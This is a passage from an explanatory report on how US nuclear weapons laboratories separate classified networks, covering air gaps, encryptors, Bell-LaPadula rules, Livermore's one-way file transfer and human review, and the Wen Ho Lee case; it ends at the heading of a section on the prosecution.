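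NNSA calls Sandia's classified cloud for email and collaboration the Secret Cloud Network. The project has probably gone beyond planning, because Stern (2025) reported in *Sandia honored with NNSA CIO awards* that a Sandia team had put a Microsoft cloud and Office 365 on the "national security network". Stern does not use the name Secret Cloud Network, but the system described has the same purpose.

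Restricted Data appears to be going to a different company. In June 2025 MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted NNSA's chief information officer as saying that one of the agency's "two big secret networks" was moving to Microsoft 365 and that the other, which supports the stockpile, had begun connecting to Amazon's cloud. NNSA (2026) then announced a cloud with Amazon Web Services to connect its laboratories and plants, the first cloud approved across the agency for Secret Restricted Data.

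A laboratory that keeps its own classified servers depends on other sites' security mostly when it exchanges files with them. When many sites keep their working files in one of these clouds, a mistake in its permissions could expose all their work at once. But one team can also fix a flaw for every site in an afternoon, while twenty sites fixing it separately might take months.

### In what sense the classified tier is air-gapped

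The government's official definition of an air gap is narrower than the everyday one. Two systems have an air gap if they have no physical connection and data passes from one to the other "only manually, under human control". This definition comes from the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems and is reproduced in the Election Assistance Commission's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017).

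By this definition, an air gap lies between two particular systems, so calling a network air-gapped makes no sense without naming the other system. Whether the laboratories' classified networks are air-gapped depends on which other system is meant.

| Other party | Air gap? |
|---|---|
| The laboratory's own unclassified networks | Yes, if people carry every file across |
| Classified networks at other US weapons sites | No; encrypted links join them |
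| British classified networks, 2011 | Yes; staff carried files on portable media |
| SIPRNet | No; a gateway or direct interconnection |
| The telephone companies' networks | No; the encryptors connect to them |

The British case illustrates the definition. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment had workstations for the American network, but Brown said that it had no direct connection to any British network. A trained reviewer checked each file before it went to the British, who could collect it from a gateway but could not reach the American sites. SIPRNet was getting a much closer connection, through a gateway that was to pass email, files and web pages between the two networks after automatic checks. Brown's team was also considering a one-way link for bringing in files from less sensitive networks, which would be a physical connection too.

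Red therefore has no air gap from the telephone companies' networks, because a wire leaves the laboratory through an encryptor. In commercial usage, this can still count as an air gap. TechTarget's *Air gapping* includes "logical" air gaps, in which encryption or access rules separate systems on the same network. A service sold as "air-gapped" on that definition may not meet the definition in the government's glossary.

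In using encryptors, the laboratories rely on the NSA to have approved a sound design, on the manufacturer to have built it faithfully, and on their own staff to protect the keys and connect the cables to the correct sides. An adversary can also record the encrypted traffic now and try to decrypt it later. Weapons designs stay sensitive for decades, so the encryption has to remain secure for that long.

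In January 2025 a Sandia team began using commercial encryption products, with the NSA's approval, to let people reach the national security network from outside the sites over unclassified lines. Sandia News' *Cyber and Physical Security* describes carrying classified and unclassified information over one delivery network as a saving. It probably is, but the saving comes from replacing separate cables with encryption. Public descriptions of the service do not include access to ESN. *DOGE employees gain accounts on classified networks holding nuclear secrets* (Brumfiel and McLaughlin, 2025) reported that people could use ESN only at particular terminals in secure rooms.

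**Trust in the other sites.** The encryptor at Livermore will pass on any traffic from Los Alamos that was encrypted with the right key, even if an intruder sent it from a scientist's machine. If twenty sites are joined, an attacker can therefore start at any of them. Brown's team planned to manage accounts centrally and send copies of the directory to every site. Central management makes it easier to remove people who have left, but an attacker who controlled the central system might be able to create accounts that every site would accept.

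According to the same NPR report, thousands of employees at sites across the country can view the directories of ESN and SIPRNet. Two unnamed people with access to the networks said they had seen the names of two members of the Department of Government Efficiency in those directories. The Energy Department called the report false and denied that either man had access. Experts told NPR that an account alone would not open secret files, because need to know still applies inside the networks. That second layer limits the damage when one site makes a mistake. NNSA says it is moving towards the application-by-application checks that Order 205.1D requires.

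### What can still cross an air gap

If a laboratory unplugged every encryptor, its classified network would still need things from outside.

People bring files into a separate network on portable media, and a program can come in with the files. The best-known case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran. According to ABC-CLIO's *Air Gapping*, it entered on a USB drive. A person with access can also carry data out this way, or a program can copy files to any drive someone plugs in.

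A network with no route to the internet still needs software updates to fix newly discovered flaws, but it cannot download them, so staff must fetch each update, check it and carry it in. Delays leave known flaws unfixed, while rushing leaves little time to find out whether somebody tampered with the update at the supplier. Checking the supplier's digital signature shows that the file is the one the supplier released, but not that the supplier's own systems were free of tampering at the time.

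Supercomputers also need specialists from the companies that build them. Rarick's 2007 slides show Red Storm's network with a VPN and a box for support from Cray, its manufacturer. Naegle's diagram of the classified connections shows an encryptor and SecureNet instead, so the Cray link probably served only the unclassified side. On the classified side, a repairer would have to come to the machine. Someone allowed to open the cabinet can attach or remove a component, so clearances, escorts and rules about old disks matter as much as network controls.

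The equipment also comes from outside. In 2000 the computing programme installed the same model of Cisco switch at every laboratory, because identical equipment is easier to connect and staff could pool their knowledge. Any hidden flaw in that model would therefore have been present at all of them. A laboratory can buy through trusted suppliers and inspect samples, but it cannot examine every chip.

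Finally, circuits, screens and cables give off faint radio signals, and a sensitive receiver nearby may be able to recover some of the data. The government's TEMPEST standards address this partly by recommending minimum distances around equipment. An attacker has to get a receiver past the guards or set one up near the fence, which for most outsiders is much harder than sending an email to someone on the protected network.

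### What separation costs

The most visible drawback is duplication. Sandia planned to replace its old Crays in 1995 with several new machines, including a Cray solely for classified work. About a decade later, *Red Storm Infrastructure* noted that any service on the unclassified network would generally appear on the classified one as well. One supercomputer could serve both sides, but the smaller systems that prepare problems and display results could not. Duplication continues with the clouds, where NNSA sets up a system in an unclassified environment and then reproduces it in the classified one.

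Encryptors add expense and reduce network speed. Encryption makes each packet slightly longer, so a packet already at the maximum size has to be split. When Naegle's colleagues tested a new 10-gigabit encryptor, it handled 9.48 gigabits a second with packets of 1,440 bytes. With 1,500-byte packets, which it had to split, the speed fell to 680 kilobits a second, about 14,000 times slower. Engineers could avoid this by using packets small enough not to be split, once they knew about the problem.

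NNSA asked for $935 million for information technology and cybersecurity in fiscal year 2027, up from $688 million the year before. This is only an upper limit on the extra cost of separate networks, because it also covers unclassified systems and a laboratory with a single network would still have to defend it. Staff are probably the larger part of the extra cost, since about 86 per cent of the money NNSA provides for cybersecurity operations at its sites supports the workforce.

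When money is short, a separate network is easy to neglect, because outsiders never see it and most staff work elsewhere. *Classified Concierge at Your Service* (Rogers, Martinez and colleagues, 2016) describes Sandia's classified network in 2011 as "in a reactive mode, with little long-term planning", and reports that many people would have described the policy as "leave the lights on". The network performed poorly, lacked funding and did not meet users' needs, and its hardware was at risk of failing.

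In 2012 a survey asked the network's users to grade it on a five-point scale. The charts appear to show that 33 per cent put its performance in the bottom two grades and 37 per cent in the top two. For availability, meaning whether the network was working when they needed it, 19 per cent chose the bottom two grades and 50 per cent the top two. The network was evidently running most of the time, but many people found it slow. This fits Rarick's 2007 report that the classified network was available 99.96 per cent of the time, the same as the Restricted Network, since uptime does not measure how long users wait for files to open.

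Rogers and colleagues were presenting their own programme to repair the network, so they had some reason to make the network's earlier state look bad. But NNSA made a similar admission about its computing as a whole. DatacenterDynamics' *US nuclear weapons agency plans private cloud move* quotes a report to Congress that promised to eliminate many of the "inefficiencies and performance degradations" its workforce was experiencing.

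The team's timeline for Sandia's repairs runs from 2011 to 2017 and includes virtual servers, new storage, a rebuilt network and desktops that run on a central server instead of on each user's machine. A slow classified network is a security problem because scientists under a deadline have a reason to do as much as they can on the faster unclassified machines, and to decide for themselves which parts of a problem are safe to work on there.

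## Moving files between tiers

The materials scientist keeps her simulation code on a protected machine so that American colleagues elsewhere can help to maintain it, but she needs a copy on the classified machine to model the warhead component. Months later she may want to bring a table of unclassified results back out for a paper. Livermore publishes more about such transfers than the other two laboratories. There, her code can go in automatically, in about a quarter of an hour, without anyone reading it, but somebody else must read the table before it can come out.

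### No reading up, no writing down

The thinking behind this difference dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share a single computer. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, set out to define "secure" for such a machine. Bell and LaPadula (1973) defined it with a mathematical model in *Secure Computer Systems*.

In the model, programs represent the people who run them, and every program and file has a level. A level consists of a classification c, such as Secret, and a set K of need-to-know categories, such as particular projects. One level is at least as high as another, written (c₁, K₁) ≥ (c₂, K₂), when c₁ ≥ c₂ and K₁ includes everything in K₂. A program cleared for Secret and project A cannot read even a Confidential file from project B, because its categories don't include project B.

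Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated the model's two rules in modern notation. Slightly simplified, they are:

- **Reading.** A program may read a file only if level(program) ≥ level(file).
- **Writing.** A program may write to a file only if level(file) ≥ level(program).

The reading rule ("no reading up") is familiar from paper documents. The writing rule ("no writing down") is less obvious because it restricts people who are allowed to see the information. It exists because they cannot vouch for all the software they run. Suppose the scientist uses a plotting program with hidden code that copies every file it opens to a public folder. She has the clearance to read the warhead calculation, so any program she starts may read it too, but the writing rule stops the copy. If a program reads file A and writes file B, the two rules together require level(B) ≥ level(program)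 ≥ level(A), so information can stay at its level or move up, but not down.

Bell and LaPadula's first volume contained only the reading rule. They noted in it that this left a gap, since a program allowed to add text to a low-level file could put high-level information there. They added the writing rule in their second volume.

The writing rule uses the level at which a person is currently working, which may be lower than their clearance. Otherwise the scientist, with her Q clearance, could never send an ordinary email. While she works at the classified level, everything she writes, even a lunch order, is treated as classified and must go into a file of at least that level.

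If the rules had no exceptions, nothing would leave the classified tier. Bell and LaPadula therefore exempted "trusted" programs from the writing rule. A program is trusted if there is good reason to believe it will put information only in suitably labelled files. In a laboratory, the corresponding exception is for files that a person has read and approved for release.

Bell and LaPadula also proved the Basic Security Theorem. If a system starts with no program able to read a file above its level, and never grants an access that breaks the reading rule, it stays secure. In a revised version, this still holds if the system raises programs' clearances or lowers files' classifications. McLean (1987) objected that developers drew too much confidence from the theorem, because it can also be proved for systems that contradict the model's own idea of security. For example, a system that relabelled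 any file as unclassified whenever a user asked would meet all the conditions of the revised version. The theorem covers who may open a file with a given label, but a person still has to judge whether the label is right.

The laboratories apply the rules mostly between whole networks. Livermore is stricter than the model in one respect, because nobody on the classified side can fetch a file from the open side, so somebody on the open side has to send it. The reading rule allows a classified program to read an unclassified file, but over a network the program would have to request the file, and the request would itself be a message to the lower level. A malicious program could leak a secret bit by bit by requesting one file to signal a 1 and another to signal a 0.

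### Why the rules do not protect the receiving system

Both rules protect secrecy but not integrity, which here means that software and data still work as their makers intended. The rules allow an uncleared person's program to write to a classified file, since that moves information up. They also allow a program with a Secret clearance to read and run code that anybody on the internet could have altered.

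*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report by K. J. Biba, distinguished direct attacks, in which one program alters another's data, from indirect ones, in which an attacker gets a victim to run a harmful subroutine. Biba compared a direct attack to a stabbing and an indirect one to poisoning someone's food. Indirect attacks are the more serious threat to a classified network because its users knowingly bring in outside software.

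Biba's strictest policy reverses the secrecy rules. Each program and file also gets an integrity level, and a program may read only files whose integrity is at least as high as its own. If a laboratory gave everything from outside a low integrity level and applied the policy to its classified programs, the scientist could not use her own code on the classified network. The laboratories need files from less trusted places, so they have to find the harmful ones by other means.

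### Transfer in at Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory moves files between tiers through its File Interchange Service, which has one server each in the Collaboration Zone, the Restricted Zone, the Secure Computing Facility and iSNSI. Users can deposit and collect files on these servers but cannot log in to run anything.

1. **Account.** She must already have an account on at least one open machine and one classified machine. She fills in a request form, which her computer coordinator signs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Quick Start Guide* adds that she needs an approved plan for her classified access and a working code token for each network. Once Livermore has approved the account for inward transfers, it does not expire.
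2. **Deposit.** From a machine on the site, she connects to the server for her zone and puts the file in a folder called TO. The service cannot handle a whole folder, so she first packs her source files into a single archive.
3. **Batch.** The server scans everyone's TO folders and queues new files within five minutes. It moves them to a transfer area in batches and sends the batches in the order they formed.
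4. **Crossing.** The batch passes over the one-way link to the server on the classified side.
5. **Collection.** The file appears in her FROM folder there, typically 10 to 15 minutes after she submitted it. She logs in with her classified password and copies it to the machine where she will use it. The server deletes whatever she leaves behind after several days.

The service does not limit the size of a single file, but the link's system has a capacity of 1 terabyte. For larger one-off transfers, Livermore has a 3-terabyte tape system. Operators copy the files to tape, carry the tape to the classified side and load it there, generally within four hours.

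Livermore does not let anyone connect to the transfer servers directly from off site, even through a VPN. A person at home may still log in to an on-site machine and connect from there. The ban keeps the servers out of direct reach of the internet, but an intruder who had taken over an employee's on-site session might still be able to use it to send files in.

A user with access to both unclassified zones has to use the Restricted Zone's server, since nobody may have accounts on both servers. Only people without access to the Restricted Zone use the Collaboration Zone's server.

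File transfers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used to involve more people. The lab's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual*, from the early 2000s, describes a service that ran entirely on tape and limited each file to just under 2 gigabytes. Security rules required two people to perform and witness every transfer into the classified network. On weekends, when usually only one operator was on duty, a scientist in a hurry could phone the operations office and walk over to be the second person.

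The manual does not give a reason for the two-person rule, but a likely one is that an operator carrying tapes between the two sides could copy classified data onto a tape and take it away. The one-way link removes that risk for files going in, because no one carries a tape. It also removes two people who might have noticed something odd about a transfer.

### How a one-way link works

An ordinary fibre-optic connection usually has two strands of glass, and the equipment at each end has both a light source for sending and a sensor for receiving. A one-way link has only a light source on the sending side and only a sensor on the receiving side. Livermore does not publish the design of its own link, but commercial ones, usually called data diodes, commonly work like this. An intruder who controlled the computers at both ends could not send data back over the fibre, because the receiving side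 has no light source. This protection comes from the diode's physical construction, so unlike a firewall's, it does not depend on correct software or rules.

Most network software needs the receiver to confirm each piece of a file so that the sender can repeat any piece that went missing. OPSWAT's *Cross-Domain Transfer (Data Diode)*, the documentation for a commercial product, notes that a diode has no return path for these confirmations. Special software therefore has to run on both sides. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* calls the two halves of its own version the "pitcher" and the "catcher". The sending half can add redundant data so that the receiving half can repair small errors, or it can send everything twice, but it receives no confirmation that the file arrived.

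Livermore's users receive no message when a file reaches the classified side. In a bulletin, Livermore tells them to telephone the help desk if the file has not appeared within 15 minutes. Transfer by tape is slower, but users get an email on the open side confirming delivery.

A one-way link does not block harmful files. If someone had tampered with a library that the scientist's code depends on, the library would cross with the rest of her archive and run on the classified machine with her permissions. It could delete her files or slightly alter her results. Altered results might be worse, because she could go on trusting them.

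The attacker would have trouble learning what happened next. The harmful program could collect secrets but could not send them back over the link, so it would need another way out, such as a USB drive or data hidden in an approved transfer. An attacker who controlled the scientist's account on the open side could still send the program new commands in each file she sent in, but would get no reply over the link.

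The obvious defence is to inspect files before they cross. In OPSWAT's design, a separate system scans each file on the less sensitive side and passes only the approved ones to the diode. Scanners are good at finding known malicious programs but much worse at finding one written for a single target. Livermore may scan files too, but its manual makes each user responsible for guarding against viruses and for checking that a file faithfully contains what they meant to copy. A materials scientist can probably tell whether she has the right version of her code, but she is much less likely to find something that a skilled attacker has hidden in it.

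### Transfer out at Livermore

Livermore has no one-way link out of either classified network, so unclassified files can leave only by tape. The procedure also takes longer because two people other than the scientist must give approval, one for her account and one for each file.

To get an account for moving files between networks, a scientist first states what kinds of file she wants to move. Her division leader or department head must then approve the account. On the request form, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025), the manager assigns her to a group of reviewers and certifies that the assignment is appropriate. Her permission lasts one year unless the form gives another date, and Livermore closes accounts that users don't renew promptly.

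**Review.** The reviewer is a derivative classifier, a trained person who decides from official guidance whether a document is classified. "Derivative" means the classifier applies decisions the government has already made, not new ones. The Department of Energy's *Derivative Classifier* allows these classifiers to confirm that an unmarked document is unclassified, or to determine that it is classified, within the subjects their written authority covers.

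The classifier determines whether the scientist's table contains classified information. The table may never have contained any, but the laboratory had to treat it as classified because it came from a classified machine, which cannot distinguish classified numbers from unclassified ones. This review is not declassification. Derivative classifiers at Los Alamos, for example, are not allowed to declassify anything.

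Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Derivative Classifier (DC) Pool Change* (2012) is the form for appointing the reviewers. They must hold Q clearances, and their authority to review expires on a set date. They may not review their own files, so a scientist who is a classifier still needs a colleague's agreement. A division head and an associate director sign the form.

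The older manual describes the steps in most detail, and the current one still refers to the same review software.

1. The scientist copies the table to the TO folder on the classified tape server and tells a classifier in her group that it is there. They normally discuss what it contains.
2. The classifier moves the file to a review area that she cannot reach. This prevents her, or a program running under her name, from changing the file after the classifier has read it.
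3. The classifier copies the file to another classified machine and reads it there.
4. If the file passes, the classifier records what type of data it is, and the software moves it to the queue for the tape. If it fails, the software deletes it and overwrites the space it occupied on the server. The scientist finds the result in a log.
5. Operators write the approved files to tape and carry the tape to a server on the open side. Livermore tells users to allow one to two hours for this after the classifier has submitted the file.

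Livermore tightened these rules around 2001 or 2002. It ended two categories of user, one for administrative information and one for subjects it had designated as unclassified, and withdrew "permits" that had made some reviews lighter. The older manual's wording suggests the changes followed new security requirements, though it does not mention a specific event. A few years earlier, the government had discovered that Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, had copied weapons codes to an unclassified network.

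Livermore normally lets only plain text out, because a person can read all of it. A word-processor file may contain deleted passages, comments and the name of the folder it came from, none of which appear on the printed page. Plain text can also hide things. If a line ends with a control character other than the usual one, the next line can overwrite it on the screen. Livermore wrote its own viewer, which displays such lines, counts them at the top of the file and sounds a bell at each. The viewer also rings at any character outside the standard set, and does not treat a file as text if more than 1 per cent of it consists of such characters.

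The viewer would not catch data disguised as ordinary numbers. Suppose a table has 100,000 results, each with more digits than the calculation justifies, and a program replaces the last two digits of each result with digits that encode a secret. Two digits can carry about 6.6 bits, so the table would hold about 83 kilobytes, or nearly 28 pages of text. The classifier would see only plausible numbers. Rounding the results to the digits that matter would remove the hidden message and make the table easier to read.

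A classifier who wants to approve anything other than text needs a written plan, approved by the computer security office, for making sure the file contains no hidden information.

### Images, and facts that are secret only together

Livermore has a separate process for the pictures and films that simulations often produce. Its manual refers users to the help desk and gives no details, but the reason for the separate process is fairly clear, since an image can hide other data. A screen-sized picture of 1,920 by 1,080 dots stores about 6.2 million colour values. A program could change the last bit of each without any viewer noticing, and so hide about 780 kilobytes, or some 260 pages of text. Every frame of an animation could carry that much. Saving the picture again at lower quality usually destroys the hidden data, so Livermore's process might include this step.

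A picture can also reveal a secret even if it contains no hidden data. For example, a plot of how a component deforms shows the component's shape, and a scale along the edge of the plot shows its size. The same curve without the scale might be harmless.

Sinkula (2018), in *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, describes two ways in which unclassified facts can become classified in combination. The first is association, in which two facts may each be public but the connection between them is secret. For example, a journal may have published the properties of a metal, and everyone may know that a warhead contains a certain kind of part, but a statement that the part is made of that metal could be classified. The second is compilation, in which a large number of harmless items becomes classified because of how someone has selected or arranged them, or because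 the collection is complete. Ten years of delivery dates, for example, might reveal how fast a factory can work, even if no single date would.

Classifiers handle an association by looking it up in a guide, which lists the combinations that the government regards as classified. Compilations are harder, because if no guide covers one, only a more senior official can decide whether it is classified. For nuclear weapons information, that official is the director of the Energy Department's classification office.

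The transfer service handles one file at a time, which makes associations easier to catch than compilations. Suppose the scientist sends out twelve small tables over a year, each giving the metal's response at a different pressure. Each table might pass review, although a classifier would have stopped all twelve if they had been submitted together. A rule that Sinkula calls the "Keystone Principle" forbids dividing classified information into unclassified parts, but a reviewer can enforce it only by remembering or looking up what has already gone out. Different classifiers in the same group may also have approved different tables. Livermore's software records each approved file's name and owner, so an investigator could reconstruct the series afterwards.

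The same problem arises without any transfer between networks. According to Sinkula, someone can create a classified association by replying to an unclassified email and adding a comment. The original message, and perhaps the comment, was unclassified on its own, but the reply contains both and is on an unclassified system.

### How long a review takes

The two directions differ most in how much data they can carry. The sizes below assume plain text at one byte per character, 3,000 characters per page, and a classifier spending two minutes on each page.

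| File | Size | Pages | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity curve with 500 points | 10 kilobytes | About 3 | About 7 minutes |
| Draft of a paper | 60 kilobytes | 20 | 40 minutes |
| Detailed simulation output | 5 megabytes | About 1,700 | About 56 hours |
| Full simulation output | 1 gigabyte | About 333,000 | About 11,000 hours |

A classifier would need seven eight-hour days to review the 5-megabyte file. The one-way link would carry a file that size in the other direction in about 15 minutes. Reviewing the gigabyte would take one person more than five years of full-time work, although a gigabyte is only a thousandth of the inward link's capacity.

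Nobody would spend two minutes on each of 1,700 pages of numbers. Skimming at ten seconds a page would take under five hours, but would check little more than whether the pages looked alike. In practice the classifier would probably ask what the columns mean, check a sample and rely on the scientist's description of the rest. This is a reasonable way to catch an honest mistake, such as a column she forgot to remove, but it gives little protection against a scientist who lies about what the file contains.

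The more useful effect is on what people ask to send. If the scientist knows that a full output file will take a colleague a week to review, she will extract only the 500 points she needs for her paper. The classifier can then read every line and has a better chance of seeing what the curve reveals.

This limit comes entirely from the reviewers. The tapes can carry terabytes, so if a classifier approved a huge file without reading it, the equipment would not slow it down. A 2026 draft standard for protecting model weights would explicitly limit the rate at which data can leave, regardless of how much reviewers are willing to read.

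Reviewers are also scarce. Sinkula notes that derivative classifiers at Los Alamos are almost always senior permanent staff with expertise in a relevant science. They must pass a test to be appointed and another every two years, and take refresher training every year. Each may review only in the subjects for which they have written authority. A laboratory cannot quickly hire more of them when a project needs many files reviewed, and the people who qualify are the ones most in demand for other work on its weapons projects.

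A classifier who marks a Confidential document as Secret has misclassified it, just like one who marks a document too low. Los Alamos rarely penalises honest errors of interpretation, but it can withdraw a grossly careless classifier's authority. A classifier who is unsure can consult a colleague or the classification office, and an author who disagrees can challenge the decision, up to the Energy Department. These practices make reviewers less likely to refuse everything to protect themselves, which would give scientists another reason to work on the unclassified side.

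A file can pass classification review and still be unfit to share. Derivative classifiers at Los Alamos are not allowed to carry out export-control reviews, so a classifier there could correctly pass a file that no foreign colleague may see. At Livermore, the scientist's table would arrive on the Restricted Zone's server if she had access to that zone, but she would still have to find out whether it could go on to the Collaboration Zone.

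### Los Alamos, Sandia and the national rules

Los Alamos does not appear to have published how files pass between Yellow and Red, but Sinkula's handbook shows that the laboratory requires more review for larger audiences. A technical web page for the Yellow network needs approval from one derivative classifier. Los Alamos, like Livermore, uses the name "green", in this case for servers that the public can read. A page for one of these servers goes through the laboratory's system for releasing publications, and the classification office reviews it unless Los Alamos has already designated its subject as unclassified.

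Moving files within the classified tier is much simpler. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives its classified users commands that copy files directly to the file systems and archives of Los Alamos and Sandia. The instructions do not mention a classifier. The file stays at the same level, so the writing rule does not block the transfer, and encrypted links protect the file in transit. A scientist can therefore send a terabyte of warhead calculations to another state far more easily than she can move one page to the unclassified computer on her own desk.

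Livermore also has a web system, DC-REV, in which classifiers can review and comment on documents, even from off site. People may upload material before anyone has decided whether it is classified. The laboratory says the designers therefore encrypted and isolated the stored files and gave each reviewer a temporary desktop, which the system erases at logoff. If a document turns out to be classified, staff should have fewer copies to find and remove.

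Bachicha, who leads Sandia's work on transfers between networks, calls the equipment a "cross domain transfer solution". This may be a one-way diode or "sneakernet", which means carrying files on foot. Another Sandia team wanted to keep the same applications running on two networks and automatically copy each new version from one to the other. The copying had to work through a diode that returned no acknowledgement, so the sending side could not confirm that the two networks still matched. Sandia does not seem to have published how a scientist there gets a file out of the classified network.

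Under a programme called Raise the Bar, the NSA's National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office sets national requirements for diodes and similar devices that join networks of different classification. These requirements very probably apply to the laboratories' classified systems too, because those systems already follow interagency rules for national security systems.

Much of what the public knows about Raise the Bar comes from companies that sell the equipment. Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks* describes a requirement that traffic to or from a "high threat" network pass through hardware that physically allows data to flow in only one direction. A high-threat network might be the internet, an ally's network, or any network with a lower classification than the one it connects to. BAE Systems advertises its diode as the first to be named compliant.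 Both companies have a financial interest in customers believing that they need a diode, but government buyers would soon notice if either company misdescribed the rules.

If Owl's description is right, two networks that need to exchange data in both directions must have two one-way devices, one pointing each way, with checks on what passes through each. Those checks are usually automatic, for example confirming that a message follows a fixed format and that each field contains a permitted value. That can work for position reports from aircraft, which all look alike. It would be much harder to write a check that detects whether a new table of material properties reveals something about a warhead.

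New Zealand publishes similar rules. The information security manual of its signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), requires a diode on any one-way gateway between networks of different classifications. A diode that has passed a fairly basic independent evaluation is enough between a Restricted network and an unclassified one, but connecting a Confidential network to an unclassified one requires a "high assurance" diode, the agency's more demanding category. These rules apply to the device, so they don't cover Livermore's outward route, where no device joins the two networks and people approve a tape and carry it.

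## Two cases in which classified data reached unclassified networks

At Livermore, a colleague has to approve every file before it leaves a classified network. In the early 1990s, Los Alamos let the file's owner decide. This let Wen Ho Lee, an engineer who worked on the laboratory's weapons codes, move a large collection of weapons data in 1993 and 1994 to a network that anyone with his password could reach over the internet. The laboratory found out in 1999. In 2007, people connected with the company that ran Los Alamos put classified information into ordinary e-mails, which no technical control was able to stop.

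### A network divided by software

Lee joined X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons, in 1980 and held a Q clearance. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Indictment* describes four partitions in the computing system he used: Open (green), Administrative (blue), National Security (yellow) and Secure (red). People without a clearance could use the green partition, but only for unclassified work. The red partition accepted both classified and unclassified work, and all its users needed Q clearances. The colours have since changed meaning. Yellow is now the laboratory's default unclassified network, so "yellow" in a document from the 1990s probably refers to something else.

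Each partition had its own computers, but until 1995 they all shared one archive, the Common File System. Every file had a partition colour and a classification level, and the software blocked open machines from using classified files. Keeping warhead designs off the open network therefore depended on these labels and the software that enforced them.

Scientists had a good reason to want to move files between partitions. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh told the Senate after the case ended that the red partition had more computing power, so X Division scientists often ran unclassified problems there and moved the results back to the open side (Reno and Freeh, 2000, *Statement for the Record*). A computer called Machine C transferred the results, a process the laboratory called "down-partitioning".

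Before using Machine C, a Q-cleared user had to check that the file contained nothing classified and mark it as unclassified. Nobody else had to look at it. Bell and LaPadula had exempted only trusted programs from their rule against writing data to a lower classification level, but Los Alamos in effect gave the exemption to every Q-cleared user for their own files. This was close to McLean's hypothetical system that relabels any file as unclassified whenever a user asks.

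### How Lee moved the files

Reno and Freeh's account and the indictment agree on the usual procedure.

1. Lee gathered classified files in his red directories and packed them into a single archive file.
2. He saved the archive again with the instruction "CL=U", which told the system that its classification level was unclassified.
3. He used Machine C to move it from the red partition to the green one.
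4. He saved it in a green directory under his own name, and usually deleted the relabelled copy on the red side.
5. He went to a colleague's office in T Division, outside X Division's security perimeter, and copied the archives from the green partition to portable tapes.

Lee needed the colleague's computer because X Division's scientists did not then have their own tape drives. They could copy to tape only with the help of a computer specialist, who might have asked questions. The colleague had a drive, but his computer could not reach the red partition, so Lee could make the tapes only because he had already moved the files to the green partition.

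According to Reno and Freeh, the records showed that Lee spent hours trying and failing to move classified files into unclassified space before he found a way. The whole process took nearly 40 hours over 70 days. The software's controls would probably have stopped a scientist who typed the wrong command, but they could not stop an authorised user who kept trying and was willing to enter a false label.

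### What was in the archives

The indictment lists 19 archives, 15 classified as Secret Restricted Data and four as Confidential Restricted Data. They held three main kinds of material.

- **Source codes** are the human-readable programs that simulate a weapon. Some dealt with the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon, in which explosives compress plutonium, and others with the second stage, which produces most of the energy.
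- **Input decks** describe a particular weapon to the program, including its exact dimensions and materials.
- **Data files** record how materials behave at extreme temperatures and densities, for example how pressure changes as a metal heats up.

A scientist needs all three to simulate a weapon, and the collection contained them all. One archive held a version of a design code that ran on an ordinary Sun workstation, though it lacked some of the physics in the supercomputer version.

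Several archives held mostly unclassified files. In one, 22 of the 25 files were unclassified, and the other three were images from simulations of a first stage. A reviewer who sampled a few files from such an archive could easily have passed it.

Reno and Freeh put the total at the equivalent of 400,000 pages, which would take a classifier more than six years of full-time work to read at two minutes a page. A classifier could have checked the file names instead. The Attorney General's Review Team's *Final Report* (2000), often called the Bellows report, records an FBI agent's view that Los Alamos scientists would have recognised the files as classified from their names alone. A second person with a list of the names and the power to refuse would very likely have stopped the transfers on the first day.

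The two sides disagreed about how sensitive the files were. Stephen Younger, a senior Los Alamos manager, testified that in the wrong hands the collection could "change the global strategic balance". A colleague said the only other complete sets were at Los Alamos and Livermore. Defence experts disputed the laboratory's assessment, and the defence argued that much of the information was already public. Reno and Freeh replied that those experts had not examined the tapes. The dispute never reached a jury.

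Accounts also differ on whether the files were classified. The Congressional Research Service's report to Congress, *China*, says that the information was "not classified at the time", but the indictment gives a classification for every archive. The two may refer to different things, because weapons design information counts as Restricted Data even before anybody has reviewed or marked it. If the laboratory had not yet formally classified some of the files, Lee's lawyers had a reasonable point about how seriously it had treated them, but he still had a duty to keep them off the open network.

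### Why nobody noticed

The archives stayed on the open partition, some for up to six years, until Lee began deleting them in January 1999. Anyone with his employee number and password could have downloaded them from any country. The Review Team found that Lee connected from Taiwan in 1998, opened one of the archives and copied two unclassified files out of it. The FBI could not tell from the logs whether he or somebody using his password had also copied classified files.

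The laboratory's computers recorded each transfer against the user's employee number, and those logs were available in 1994, but someone had to ask to see them. The FBI opened an inquiry into Lee in April 1994 because of a contact with Chinese weapons scientists, and he kept moving files for more than a month afterwards. Agents did not look at his computer directories, and the inquiry closed in November 1995.

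In May 1996 the FBI began a full investigation into whether Lee had given China information about the W-88 warhead. An agent soon asked headquarters whether the FBI could search Lee's laboratory computer. FBI lawyers answered that this would require a special court order unless the computers displayed a warning that users might be monitored. Los Alamos staff reportedly told the agents there was no such warning.

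In fact, warnings appeared on the laboratory's shared computers and on X Division's own systems, and Lee had signed a form agreeing to monitoring in April 1995. An agent had collected copies of the laboratory's monitoring policies but never sent them to the lawyers. On 6 May 1997 another agent asked someone at the laboratory whether Lee knew enough about computers to download information from a mainframe to a disk. According to the Review Team, Lee had copied classified files to another tape less than a month earlier.

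The laboratory barred Lee from his section of X Division on 23 December 1998, after he disclosed previously unreported contacts with foreign scientists. Early in January he asked the computer help desk to restore his account on the division's secure server. Nobody had told the help desk why the account was blocked, so the staff reactivated it, and he deleted files there. Between 20 January and 10 February he also deleted more than 360 files from the shared archive. When he noticed that the deleted files were "not going away", the help desk explained that the system kept backup copies for some days and told him how to delete those copies.

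Investigators finally searched his office, with his consent, in March 1999. They found a printed list of files, and a physicist recognised the names. Los Alamos recovered the deleted files from older backups. The discovery came from an espionage investigation into a different matter, not from the network's own controls.

### The prosecution

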